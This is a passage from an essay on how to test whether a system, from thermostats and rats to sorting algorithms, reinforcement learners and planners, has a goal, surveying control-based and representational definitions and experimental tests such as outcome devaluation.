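Interpretationists can agree with much of this and still deny that the measurements are arbitrary. Speed is also relative, since a passenger walking down a train moves at one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but once someone specifies which is meant, the answer is not up to the observer. Likewise, anyone who uses the same variables and utility function will find that the 0.8 mouse scores 0.19. The result can also differ from what the person who chose the variables and utility function hoped to find, which is what section 1 required of a test.

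The comparison with speed is only partly convincing, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out the mathematics of frames for agency. They suggest that observers might choose between frames by how well each one predicts or explains behaviour. That would fit Dennett's view, but it won't always select a single frame, since "it wants cheese" and "it wants to stop being hungry" may predict behaviour equally well.

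When frames give different verdicts, the reason is often easy to find. Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too hot the other half, and heating makes it comfortable only when it is cold. A working thermostat switches the heater on or off as needed, and a broken one leaves it on. If the outcome in the model is the state of the heater, the broken thermostat gets the maximum score of 0.69 for the goal of keeping the heater on. If the outcome is a comfortable room, the working thermostat scores 0.69 and the broken one scores zero, because it succeeds no more often than switching the heater at random would. But in a room that is always too cold, both thermostats heat all the time and score 0.69 for comfort, so a test can distinguish them only if the room sometimes gets too hot.

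## Goals as states a system restores after disturbance

Under control-based definitions, a system has a goal if it brings about some state and restores that state when something disturbs it. For example, someone can tell a working thermostat from one stuck in the "on" position by bringing a portable heater into a cold room. Once the room gets too warm, only the working thermostat switches off the heater it controls.

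### From feedback to fields

The idea goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. They addressed the old puzzle that a goal lies in the future and so can't cause what a system does now. Their solution was negative feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from a reference state and acts to reduce the difference. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, which keeps measuring the gap between its position and the heat source and steers to close it. The gap exists now, so nothing in the future has to act on the missile. The study of such feedback loops became known as cybernetics.

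Philosophers then disagreed about whether to define goals by behaviour or by mechanism. In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff required a system to behave flexibly, changing what it does to suit its target. Nagel also required an internal organisation in which some parts of the system compensate for changes in others. When a target ship moves, for example, its sound reaches a homing torpedo from a new angle, and the torpedo's parts respond to one another until the rudder has turned the torpedo back towards the ship.

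The biologist Daniel McShea instead looked outside the system, proposing that a goal-directed thing moves within a larger "field" that guides it. For the torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from the ship. For a bacterium swimming towards food, it is a chemical gradient, and for a person groping for a light switch in the dark, it is the surface of the wall. A torpedo that has gone off course can recover because the ship's sound still reaches it. McShea offered this field theory as an account of how goal-directed systems are built, not as a definition. The theory implies that a program can correct only for what it can detect through its inputs.

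All these accounts rely on plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. It is persistent with respect to an outcome if it compensates for any disturbance within a certain range and so stays on course for the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome without that compensation. A torpedo is plastic if it finds its target ship whether it starts from the south or the west, and persistent if it follows a passing pod of whales and then turns back to the ship.

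On the view Tugby takes from Nagel and his contemporaries, a system is goal-directed if it is both plastic and persistent, regardless of its history or its designer's intentions. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even though its designer intended something else.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned the two properties into numbers. Their formula for persistence is

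P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where N is the number of moves a system makes, G is the number that take it closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner makes 100 moves, of which 70 take it closer to its charger, and a machine rolling about at random would get closer half the time. Its persistence is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A machine that always moves closer scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. If the machine is in a corner where every possible move takes it closer, R is 1 and the formula has no answer, because an aimless machine would do the same.

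To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and fit a straight line. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope of the line. If each extra metre of distance adds one metre to the path, plasticity is 1, and if it adds four, plasticity is 0.25. Nagel asked whether the system reaches the goal at all from different starting points. Lee and McShea use path length instead because even something wandering at random along a line or over a plane will reach the goal eventually if nothing stops it.

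Lee and McShea measured *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them rose steadily towards one end. The bacteria swim in straight runs, then tumble and set off in a random direction, but their runs last longer when the concentration is rising. They counted each half-second as a move. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) went up the gradient, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Most of the channel gave similar values. Plasticity was 0.71 for reaching one line across the channel and 0.50 for another line further up the gradient.

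They also asked one person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving a finger from point to point on a grid, and repeated this 40 times. On average, the person began to feel the heat about 10 centimetres away. Persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within roughly that distance, and mostly between 0.09 and 0.26 farther out. It fell below zero at two of the larger distances, where there were few moves to count. Average persistence beyond the range of the heat was still above zero, partly because the person avoided the edges of the plate to cover new ground. Plasticity was only 0.18.

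Taken at face value, the bacteria were about three or four times as plastic as the person, depending on the line. Lee and McShea warn against this comparison because the two tasks were so different. The bacterial figures are also doubtful because the researchers chose the position of the first line arbitrarily and counted only bacteria that reached a line while the camera could follow them. They don't expect this to have biased the slope, but it left out the bacteria that wandered longest, and counting only quick arrivals makes even aimless swimming look efficient.

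Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components, persistence and plasticity. Someone who zigzags towards a goal in tiny steps is persistent but not very plastic, while someone who dithers most of the time but occasionally heads straight for the goal is plastic but not very persistent.

These measures are useful for comparing systems whose goal is not in dispute, such as two generations of floor-sweeping robots. They can't show whether a program has a goal, or which one, because Lee and McShea set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed, and anyone who uses their formulas must already know where the goal is.

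### The test for the controlled variable

The control theorist William Powers proposed a procedure for identifying an organism's goal. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he argued that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to values set inside them. An observer can't see those values, but can guess which variable the organism is controlling and test the guess by trying to change that variable.

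In an example with invented numbers, a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, and a tester guesses that it controls the temperature of the room. She calculates that opening the window would cool the room by 8 degrees, to 12, if nothing opposed the change. When she opens it, the room cools by only half a degree, to 19.5, so something has cancelled the other 7.5 degrees of cooling.

Finally, she finds out how the system senses the variable and stops it from doing so. She puts the thermostat's sensor in a small box kept at 20 degrees. The heater then runs as it did before she opened the window, and the room cools to 12 degrees. When she takes the sensor out of the box, the room warms back to 19.5 degrees.

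The heater produces extra heat because the room remains half a degree below 20. Suppose that for each degree below 20, the heater adds enough heat to raise the room's temperature by 15 degrees. If the temperature falls by d degrees, then d = 8 − 15d, so d = 0.5. A more responsive heater would leave a smaller gap, but this kind of heater always needs some gap to produce the extra heat.

If the room had cooled by the full 8 degrees, the tester would have had to drop her guess that the thermostat controls temperature. She would also have to drop the guess that it controls humidity if opening the window changed the humidity by as much as she expected. Blocking the sensor guards against crediting the thermostat when the room cools less than expected for another reason. She might have overestimated the effect of the window, or the walls might hold heat better than she thought, but putting the sensor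 in a box would change neither.

The test can also distinguish between possible goals that usually coincide. If the tester holds a candle near the thermostat's sensor, the heater cuts out and the room gets cold. The thermostat therefore controls the temperature at its sensor, and controls the temperature of the room only as long as the two match. This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about how finely to describe a goal, since a tester can often disturb one candidate without disturbing the other.

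### Twenty-six criteria

Some biologists now apply the control view well beyond thermostats and whole animals. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) applies it to cells, tissues, ant colonies and machines. It describes a significant agent as one that takes measurements, compares them with a set value and tries to reduce the difference. It defines intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means, and lists 26 characteristics that go with it, from persistence and plasticity, through learning, planning and language, to metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and morality. Roughly, the more of these an agent has, the more intelligent it is.

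Only persistence and plasticity are required. Levin and Resnik say that a thermostat has both, unlike a chunk of granite. They define plasticity slightly more strictly than Nagel did, adding that the goal should be changeable, as when someone turns a thermostat's dial.

The list is a helpful reminder of how much a system can lack and still have a goal in this sense, but it is less useful as a test. Levin and Resnik don't say how to measure most of the characteristics or how much each one counts, and some overlap, such as having several ways to reach a goal and choosing between them to suit the circumstances. Their view is closer to Dennett's than to Nagel's, because they say that a goal exists whenever the tools of goal-based science work well on a system, and that detecting agency depends on the observer.

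One sign of a goal, for Levin and Resnik, is that an experimenter can get a complicated result by doing very little. They cite work in which a stimulus during the first 24 hours set off the regrowth of a leg over a year and a half. They argue that it makes sense to treat the cells as pursuing a goal if the cells do the rest without further instructions. But a small trigger with a large effect isn't enough. One push can topple a mile of dominoes, but they stop falling if someone takes a few out of the middle. To test for a goal, the experimenter also has to interfere with the regrowing leg and see whether the cells correct for it.

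### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for such abilities in sorting algorithms, which are simple programs that put a list of numbers in order. In the usual version of bubble sort, one program goes through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order until none are left. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each number is a "cell" that moves left if it is smaller than its left neighbour and right if it is larger than its right neighbour. They also rewrote insertion sort and selection sort so that each cell followed its own rule.

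They then "froze" some cells so that these could not move by themselves. The self-sorting lists ended up with fewer numbers out of order than lists sorted in the usual way. Self-sorting bubble sort with three frozen cells left an average of 2.6 errors in a list of 100 if other cells could push the frozen ones, and 5.4 if they could not.

Some lists became less sorted before they became more sorted. In one example, a frozen cell kept the number 3 from moving to third place, so it moved to fourth. This made the list less sorted until the 5 and the 6 swapped. Zhang and colleagues call this "delayed gratification" and measured it by comparing how much order a list lost with how much it gained afterwards. For self-sorting bubble sort, their index rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. It also rose for insertion sort, but selection sort showed no clear trend.

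Finally, they mixed cells that followed different algorithms. Partway through sorting, cells with the same algorithm tended to be next to each other, although no cell could detect which algorithm another was using. When they mixed bubble and selection sort, the proportion of matching neighbours rose from 0.5 to a peak of 0.72. The peak was 0.65 in control runs, in which both labels stood for the same algorithm.

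Zhang and colleagues define a goal as a state that a system can still reach, to some extent, when various things get in its way. By that standard, a self-sorting list has the goal of being in order, because if someone swaps two numbers halfway through, the cells will swap them back. Critics can reasonably dispute whether the dips and the clusters show any further competency.

"Delayed gratification" suggests giving up a benefit now for a larger one later, but the cells give up nothing, because they neither calculate nor use the score that dips. Zhang and colleagues describe the cells' rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback", since no cell checks whether its move has helped. There is some feedback through the list, however, because each comparison depends on earlier moves. Zhang and colleagues argue that the dips are not mere wandering, because bubble and insertion sort backtrack more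 when there are more frozen cells. But obstacles could cause more dips without any problem-solving, just as a stream bends more often when there are more rocks in it. Following McDermott's remedy, we could call the index "dip size", which describes the same finding without suggesting patience.

The clusters may also have a simple explanation. Selection sort needed about 1,100 swaps to sort a list and bubble sort about 2,450, so the faster cells may just have reached their places first and bunched together there. Zhang and colleagues say their follow-up experiment fits this explanation. They also suggest the clustering "aims" for a particular level, but they did not break up the clusters to see whether they formed again. When the sorting pulls the clusters apart, they stay apart, as we would expect if nothing were controlling them.

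In the web forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim passes on an objection from the podcaster Brett Hall, who argues that once each number follows its own rules, one is no longer studying the original algorithm. This is a fair point about the clusters, which need cells with different rules. It weakens the findings about dips less, because the usual versions of the algorithms also had dips.

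### Marbles and foxes

A marble in a bowl seems to satisfy the definition. It reaches the bottom from any side and rolls back there if someone flicks it. Nagel excluded it because it has no parts that compensate for changes in one another. Lee and McShea treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so their approach can include the marble as a very simple case.

Busseniers and colleagues suggest a more principled reason to exclude it. They say a goal state is not a natural equilibrium, and a system has to keep using energy to reach it and stay there. The heater burns fuel all winter, whereas the marble stays at the bottom of the bowl without using energy. Similarly, a sailing boat can use the wind to travel against it, unlike a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it.

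Powers's test also excludes the marble. If the tester presses on it steadily from one side, it moves exactly as far as physics predicts from its weight and the slope of the bowl. The thermostat also does exactly what physics predicts once we include the heater in the calculation, so the tester has to define "without control" precisely. The change "without control" is the change that would happen if she disconnected the suspected sensor and left everything else as it was. She can do this to a thermostat, but a marble has no sensor to disconnect.

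In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected more generally that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's definition covers far too much. Populations of foxes and rabbits are a harder case for it than the marble. If hunters kill half the foxes, there will be more rabbits, and with more to eat the foxes will recover. Busseniers and colleagues count such predator–prey dynamics as negative feedback. The animals use energy, and this feedback would stop if someone supplied a fixed amount of food regardless of the number of foxes. But few people would say that the foxes and rabbits together have the goal of keeping a certain number of foxes.

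A defender of the control view can require a system with a goal to have a separate reference value, which can change while the rest of the system stays much the same. A thermostat's dial sets such a value, and a fever raises the temperature that the body maintains. No such setting exists for the number of foxes, which depends on how fast the foxes hunt and how fast they and their prey breed and die. This requirement excludes the foxes, but a tester can't always check for a reference value by observing the system from outside.

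The definition still covers thermostats and the float valve in a toilet cistern. That would be a serious fault in a definition of wanting, but it matters less in a definition of a goal, as long as claims about a device's goal can be shown to be wrong. For example, a tester who guesses that the float valve controls the water's temperature will soon find that it doesn't.

### The Holy Grail and the mousehole

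In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected to the idea that a goal requires feedback from the thing sought, because people can search for things that don't exist, such as the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone. No signal can come from the Grail to correct a knight's course, so by that definition a knight searching for it has no goal.

The usual reply is that the knight has the goal because of what he *would* do if the Grail were there. Tugby doubts that anyone can turn this into a definition without counterexamples. A cat waiting at a mousehole would normally catch a mouse that came out, but not if its owner offered it salmon at that moment, even though catching a mouse was its goal. A bird of prey that always wounds its prey but never kills it may still be trying to kill it. We can add "unless something interferes", but we then have to define interference without listing every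 possible case or merely saying "anything that prevents the outcome". Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may instead be a real disposition of a system, which can't be reduced to statements about what the system would do.

These counterexamples are a bigger problem for a definition than for a test. A definition has to give the right answer in every imaginable case, but a tester can exclude the conditions that cause the trouble. With software, she can also carry out many of the "what if" experiments. If a program is searching a disk for a file that doesn't exist, she can put the file there and see whether the search stops.

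A tester can't disturb a goal state and watch the system restore it if that state is impossible. For example, a program might try one fraction after another in search of one whose square is exactly 2, but no such fraction exists. The tester can still change the 2 to 2.25, and the program will stop when it reaches 3/2. This is good evidence of what the program is searching for, but the test works only because the number the program compares each square with stands in for the missing fraction, so feedback from the outside world alone can't explain the search.

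Scheffler also argued that if no mouse ever comes out, the cat's crouching fits the goal of catching a bird as well as the goal of catching a mouse. Asking what the cat would do doesn't settle which goal it has, because it would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared.

Removing the chance to reach a possible goal is more informative. If a cat crouching by a mousehole leaves when someone blocks the hole, but stays when someone removes every chance of cream, the crouching has more to do with mice than with cream. The tester must already have thought of mice and cream to run this test. The test also can't distinguish between goals that the cat always achieves together, such as catching the mouse and eating it, until the tester finds a way to separate them.

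### Testing a program once

Software is unusually well suited to this kind of test because a tester can copy a program, restart it thousands of times from the same state, and feed it false information about its surroundings. If the test succeeds, she knows that the program uses a certain input to keep a variable near a certain value, despite disturbances of a certain kind and size. The test doesn't distinguish planning from following a simple rule, and its result is no evidence that the program feels any need to succeed.

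Suppose a tester runs an airline's rebooking assistant on a copy of the booking system. Just before the assistant pays for a seat, she makes that seat unavailable. If the assistant looks for another seat when it can see the change, but carries on as before when she hides the change, it is adjusting its actions to get a booking. She then lets it finish and cancels the passenger's seat the next day. The assistant does nothing, because its loop stopped when the booking went through. So its goal is to get the passenger rebooked once, not to make sure the passenger still has a seat on the day of the flight.

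A goal that a program pursues only once, in the distant future, is much harder to test for. For example, someone might suspect an investment program of trying to gain control of a particular company in 2045. Lee and McShea's measures need many runs, from different starting distances, towards a goal whose location is known. Powers's test needs a variable that the tester can disturb and then watch recover. A tester can measure a room's temperature at any time, but can't observe who controls the company in 2045 until that year.

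The tester could instead watch how many shares the program owns. But she would have to estimate how that number would change over two decades if the program had no such aim. The program might also sell shares for years to raise money for a later bid, and each sale would count as a move away from the goal. Copies of the program would help only if she could also give them a convincing simulation of two decades of the stock market.

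An observer can disturb a single step of a program's activity, for example by blocking one purchase of a company's shares. If the program then finds another seller, it is persistent about getting the shares. But it could respond the same way whether its further goal is to gain control of the company, collect the dividends or sell the shares at a profit next year.

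## Goals as inner representations that select actions

A tester can find out whether the investment program is buying shares for the dividends or for control of the company by making one of these outcomes worthless. For example, she can give the program convincing news that the company will never pay another dividend. If it was buying for the dividends, it should stop. If it keeps buying as before, she can reject that explanation without waiting until 2045.

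Psychologists have used this method on animals since about 1980, along with a matching definition of goal-directed action. Under that definition, an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action causes and the animal wants that outcome when it acts (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*). A habit, by contrast, is an action that past rewards have reinforced, regardless of what its outcome is worth now. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* (Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo, 2014) explicitly requires the agent to select its behaviour using internal representations of the outcomes it desires.

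A thermostat doesn't have a goal in this sense, because nothing in it records that heating warms a room. If someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold.

The two conditions correspond to a belief ("pressing this lever brings food") and a desire (for food). Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire requires experimental evidence that the two combine rationally to produce it. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) defends this standard against critics. It points out that even a sunflower's turning to the light can be explained by a desire, so the hard part is specifying when such an explanation fails. Heyes and Dickinson propose one test for the desire and another for the belief.

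### Making the outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation tests for the desire. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then used injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, to teach one group to dislike the lever food and a control group to dislike the free food. Finally, both groups could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. The group that had learned to dislike the lever food pressed less than the control group.

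Both groups had learned to dislike a food, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. So the difference can't come from illness or a general loss of appetite. The rats must have known which food the lever had delivered.

The lever must deliver no food during the test. Otherwise, a rat pressing out of habit would get a pellet it now hated and be discouraged from pressing again, even if it hadn't known in advance what the lever would bring. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats that had learned to avoid sucrose pellets pressed as much as a control group while the lever delivered nothing, but less than the controls once the pellets returned. A tester who skipped the first stage would have mistaken their habit for a goal-directed action.

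An outcome can also become more valuable. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press a lever for either water or a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived the rats of salt, those that had worked for the salt solution pressed more than the others, even though the lever no longer delivered anything. Salt had been of no particular use to them during training, so they must have learned what the lever delivered and not just that pressing it brought a reward.

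Heyes and Dickinson warn that a rat can fail the test without acting out of habit. A researcher might make hungry rats thirsty, expecting them to change how hard they work for sugar solution, and find no difference. Rats adjust only if they have previously had the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty, apparently because they have to taste a food in that state to learn what it is worth to them.

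In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) found a similar complication. Their thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Half the rats then had an injection that made them ill, and the other half had the same injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the rats injected earlier did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, the first action dropped only in rats that had tasted the sugar again after being ill. Balleine and colleagues think that the action nearest the food depends on a simpler process, in which the cues around the food attract or repel the animal. The same rat can thus pass the test with one action and fail it with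 another, and the pass may not be evidence of a goal.

### Changing what the action causes

Contingency degradation tests the belief by changing the action's effect while leaving the outcome equally attractive. If food starts to arrive just as often without a press as with one, a rat that knows what pressing does should press less.

Heyes and Dickinson give an example of behaviour that looks purposeful but fails a test of this kind. A pigeon learns that food follows a small visual signal, and it pecks at the signal. The experimenter then cancels the food whenever the pigeon pecks. Without food, the signal loses its attraction and the pigeon stops pecking. Food then follows the signal again, so the pigeon goes back to pecking and loses the food. One pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had been pecking to get food, getting food when it didn't peck should have taught it to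 stop, but instead the food made it start pecking again.

In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried the test on people. In their first experiment, 50 students saw a shape on a screen and could press a key once a second. During training, a press earned coins with probability 0.6 and waiting earned nothing. Later, without warning, the probability of earning coins by waiting rose to 0.9, while the probability for a press stayed at 0.6, so the best policy was to do nothing. For the shape with the most training, the students pressed in about 90 per cent of the seconds before the change and about 38 per cent after it.

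Some of the students kept pressing, which could again be explained by either habit or a false belief. Those who pressed most also tended to believe that pressing still produced the coins, and Molinero and colleagues point out that these students were acting on a goal and that false belief, not out of habit. A tester therefore has to check separately whether the system has noticed the change.

The two tests can also give different results after brain damage. Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which rats with damage to the hippocampus and related structures no longer responded to contingency degradation but still responded to devaluation. A system can apparently adjust to changes in an outcome's value without adjusting to changes in how its actions affect that outcome, so one test can't replace the other.

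### When an action turns into a habit

Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that moderately trained rats press a lever less for a food they no longer want, but that rats with much more training tend to keep pressing. So the definition applies to particular actions at particular times, and a rat can press a lever for a goal at first and only out of habit later.

More training doesn't always turn goal-directed actions into habits. According to Dolan and Dayan, habits develop most readily when a rat has one action, one outcome and a schedule that rewards only presses made after some time has passed. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) made food depend on the number of presses. Their rats stayed goal-directed despite extra training, and if anything became more so.

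The effect has been very hard to produce in people. In a 2009 experiment with 31 people, those who trained for three days kept pressing for a snack after they had eaten their fill of it, while those who trained for one day did not. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments in which extra training had no detectable effect, including two that repeated the 2009 task. In the last of the five, the one-day group had pressed about 2,100 times on average and the three-day group about 11,400 times. After eating as much as they wanted of one snack, both groups pressed much less for it and hardly changed how often they pressed for the other.

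Other researchers have had more success since. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game in which more training made people less sensitive to devaluation, although the most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed. Molinero and colleagues found no effect of extra training in their own students, but they cite experiments in which habits appeared when people had only a fraction of a second to respond. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour, but nobody had yet checked it against other measures of habit.

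De Wit and colleagues identify a weakness in the test. It defines habits and goal-directed control as opposites, so it can't distinguish someone who keeps pressing out of strong habit from someone who keeps pressing because they are bad at using what they know about outcomes.

### Two learners at two levers

Reinforcement learning programs come in two kinds that differ in a similar way. One kind, called model-free, stores a value for each action, based on the rewards that followed it. The other, called model-based, stores what each action leads to and works out the action's value when it has to choose. "Model" here means a stored description of what leads to what.

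Suppose two such programs each control a simulated rat with two levers. The left lever delivers a food pellet worth 10 points and the right lever delivers sugar water worth 6. After each press, the model-free learner updates the value of that lever:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (points received − old value).

After enough presses of both levers, it has stored a value close to 10 for the left lever and close to 6 for the right one, but nothing about pellets or sugar water. The model-based learner has stored that the left lever brings pellets and the right lever brings sugar water, and separately, what each reward is worth.

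Now the tester sets the worth of a pellet to zero and stops both programs from learning anything more about the levers.

| Learner | Value of left lever | Value of right lever | Next press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, before the change | 10 | 6 | left |
| Model-free, after the change | 10 | 6 | left |
| Model-based, before the change | 10 | 6 | left |
| Model-based, after the change | 0 | 6 | right |

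The model-free learner will keep pressing the left lever throughout the test, while the model-based learner will switch to the other lever on its first press, even though it has never received a worthless pellet.

If the tester lets the programs go on learning and delivers the pellets, the difference soon disappears. Each worthless pellet cuts the model-free learner's value for the left lever by a tenth, from 10 to 9, then 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90. After five presses, the value is below 6 and the learner switches too, so a tester who looked only at the hundredth press would see no difference between the programs. She can avoid this in software by turning learning off. With rats, she can only withhold the food, which itself teaches them that pressing is useless, so she needs a control group.

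Contingency degradation separates these two programs less well. Suppose a learner playing the students' game has stored 0.6 for pressing and 0 for waiting, and waiting now yields an average reward of 0.9. The model-free learner's value for waiting rises past 0.6 after about 11 waits, and then it stops pressing. A model-based learner that updates its probabilities at the same rate needs just as many waits, because it also has to learn the new probability from experience. To separate them, the tester would have to give the programs information about the change directly, but only the model-based learner has somewhere to store it.

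The evidence from people is mixed on whether habits can be equated with stored values and goals with models. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning in one task also adjusted better to devaluation in another. Model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. In an exploratory analysis of the phone experiment, however, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, and model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour. This is a problem for theories of human habits, but it matters less for the two programs, since anyone can read what they store.

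The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks the difference between the two kinds of program matters for agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He thinks those that use a model to search ahead can also do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

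The two levers show why someone might draw the line there. "Pellets are worthless now, and the right lever brings sugar water" is a reason to press the right lever, and the model-based learner presses it because it has stored and combined those two facts. The model-free learner's 10 reflects past rewards. There was a good reason for that number when the learner acquired it, but the learner didn't store the reason, so it can't detect when the reason no longer holds. Someone could still object that multiplying and comparing stored numbers is too little to count as having a reason. They would then need to say what else a reason requires, and the answer may be understanding or feeling, which no lever test measures.

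### Programs with the goal written in

Some programs store their goals explicitly. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote a well-known early example, the planner STRIPS, around 1970 for a robot called Shakey. Such a planner starts with a list of facts that are true now, a list of facts that should become true, and a list of actions. Each action is stored with the facts it requires and the facts it changes. If the goal is "parcel in room 3", the planner looks for an action that would make this true, such as putting the parcel down in room 3. This action requires the robot to be in room 3 holding the parcel, so those facts become goals too. The planner works backwards like this until it reaches an action the robot can take now.

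Such a planner passes both tests. If someone deletes "parcel in room 3" from the list, the planner no longer plans to take the parcel there. If someone changes the entry for the lift so that it no longer reaches room 3's floor, the new plan uses the stairs. The goal entry would affect the planner's choices in the same way under any name, so McDermott's complaint about misleading names doesn't apply.

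Belief-desire-intention programs add commitment, an idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. Such a program updates its beliefs, selects one of its desires, adopts a plan for achieving it and sticks to the plan without reconsidering everything at each step. In 1991, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished several degrees of commitment. A "blindly committed" program keeps an intention until it believes it has carried it out, while an "open-minded" one also drops the intention if it no longer has the goal.

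A blindly committed program can fail the devaluation test even though its goal is stored readably in its memory. Once it has set off with the parcel, deleting its desire to deliver it doesn't change what it does. A failed test therefore shows that the outcome's present value doesn't influence the action at that point, but the system may still represent the outcome.

Verschure and colleagues make a different criticism of this tradition in AI, which is that its programmers defined the goals, knowledge and actions in advance and so never explained how a system could acquire them. Adams and Dickinson's rats learned from being ill that a food was no longer worth pressing a lever for, whereas a planner's list changes only when a person or another program edits it. This is a good reason not to treat planners as a theory of animal minds. But a goal supplied by someone else can still direct behaviour,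 as when an employee delivers a parcel because the boss said so.

### The queen that comes out early

This definition is harder to apply when a program seems to have a goal that no part of it explicitly represents. Dennett described such a case in a review of *The Language of Thought* (1975), the book in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner language. A designer of chess programs had said that a rival's program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was accurate and useful to anyone playing against the program, but no part of the program explicitly represented that goal. The tendency was a by-product of everything else the program did.

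For example, an imaginary chess program gives itself a point for every square that one of its pieces can move to. After both sides have advanced the pawn in front of the king by two squares, White's queen can move to 4 squares from its starting position, but to 15 if it first moves two squares along the diagonal. Few other moves gain so many points, so the program brings its queen out early, although it has no rule about queens.

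For an interpretationist, a chess program wants its queen out if that description predicts its moves. MacDermott and colleagues' score would also be high if the queen's position were taken as the outcome. Someone who defines goals as inner representations must either find a representation of this goal in the program or deny that the program has it.

It seems right to deny that the imaginary program has the goal of bringing its queen out. If a tester sets up a position in which the queen would have fewer squares to move to after coming out, the program will have no reason to bring it out. If the tester sets the points for available squares to zero, the tendency to bring the queen out will disappear. The program is therefore directed at having many squares to move to, which in ordinary openings happens to bring the queen out. An opponent can still use the shorter description, that the program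 is trying to bring its queen out, but it will mislead them in unusual positions.

The other reply is that a representation can be implicit. Most people believe that 4,317 is greater than 12 without ever having thought about it, because they can work it out from other things they have in mind and use it when needed. Similarly, a neural network that learned chess by playing might have no entry for the queen's position but still represent it in a pattern of activity across thousands of units. Researchers can try to find such patterns.

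This reply needs a limit, because if a system implicitly represents every outcome it tends to produce, then a marble in a bowl represents the bottom of the bowl, and the definition adds nothing to a description of behaviour. A reasonable limit is that some state inside the system must vary with the outcome, and changing this state must change what the system does in a way that makes sense given the outcome. Under this limit, the imaginary program represents the number of available squares but not the aim of getting the queen out.

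### What a pass shows

A system can also pass the devaluation test without representing the outcome. Suppose the model-free learner has an extra input indicating whether pellets are good or bad that day, and that it was trained on both kinds of day. It learns to expect a reward of 10 from the left lever and 6 from the right when pellets are good, and 0 and 6 when they are bad. When the input changes to "bad", it switches to the right lever at once. But it has stored only the reward to expect from each lever under each input, not the fact that the left lever delivers pellets.

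The tester can guard against this by using a change that is new to the system. If 20 levers deliver 20 different foods, and each food can be good or bad, there are about a million combinations of good and bad foods. A learner that stores a value for every lever in every combination needs about 21 million numbers and has to experience each combination. A learner that stores which lever brings which food needs only 20 links and a list of which foods are good. If a network trains on a few thousand combinations and then chooses well in thousands of new ones, it has probably learned something that functions like those 20 links. Whether to call this a representation or just very flexible behaviour is then mostly a choice of words.

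Heyes and Dickinson give a similar reason for testing animals in unnatural situations. Evolution has fitted an animal's behaviour to its usual surroundings, so the behaviour will look rational there even if no beliefs or desires cause it. The same is true of a program in the situations it trained on.

Studies of brain damage in rats also provide evidence that the test detects a real difference. Dolan and Dayan report that damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, leaves rats goal-directed even after long training, while damage to a neighbouring part makes habits appear early. If "goal-directed" and "habitual" were only an observer's labels for more and less flexible behaviour, we would not expect damage to different parts to remove one and leave the other.

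### A fair test for a language model agent

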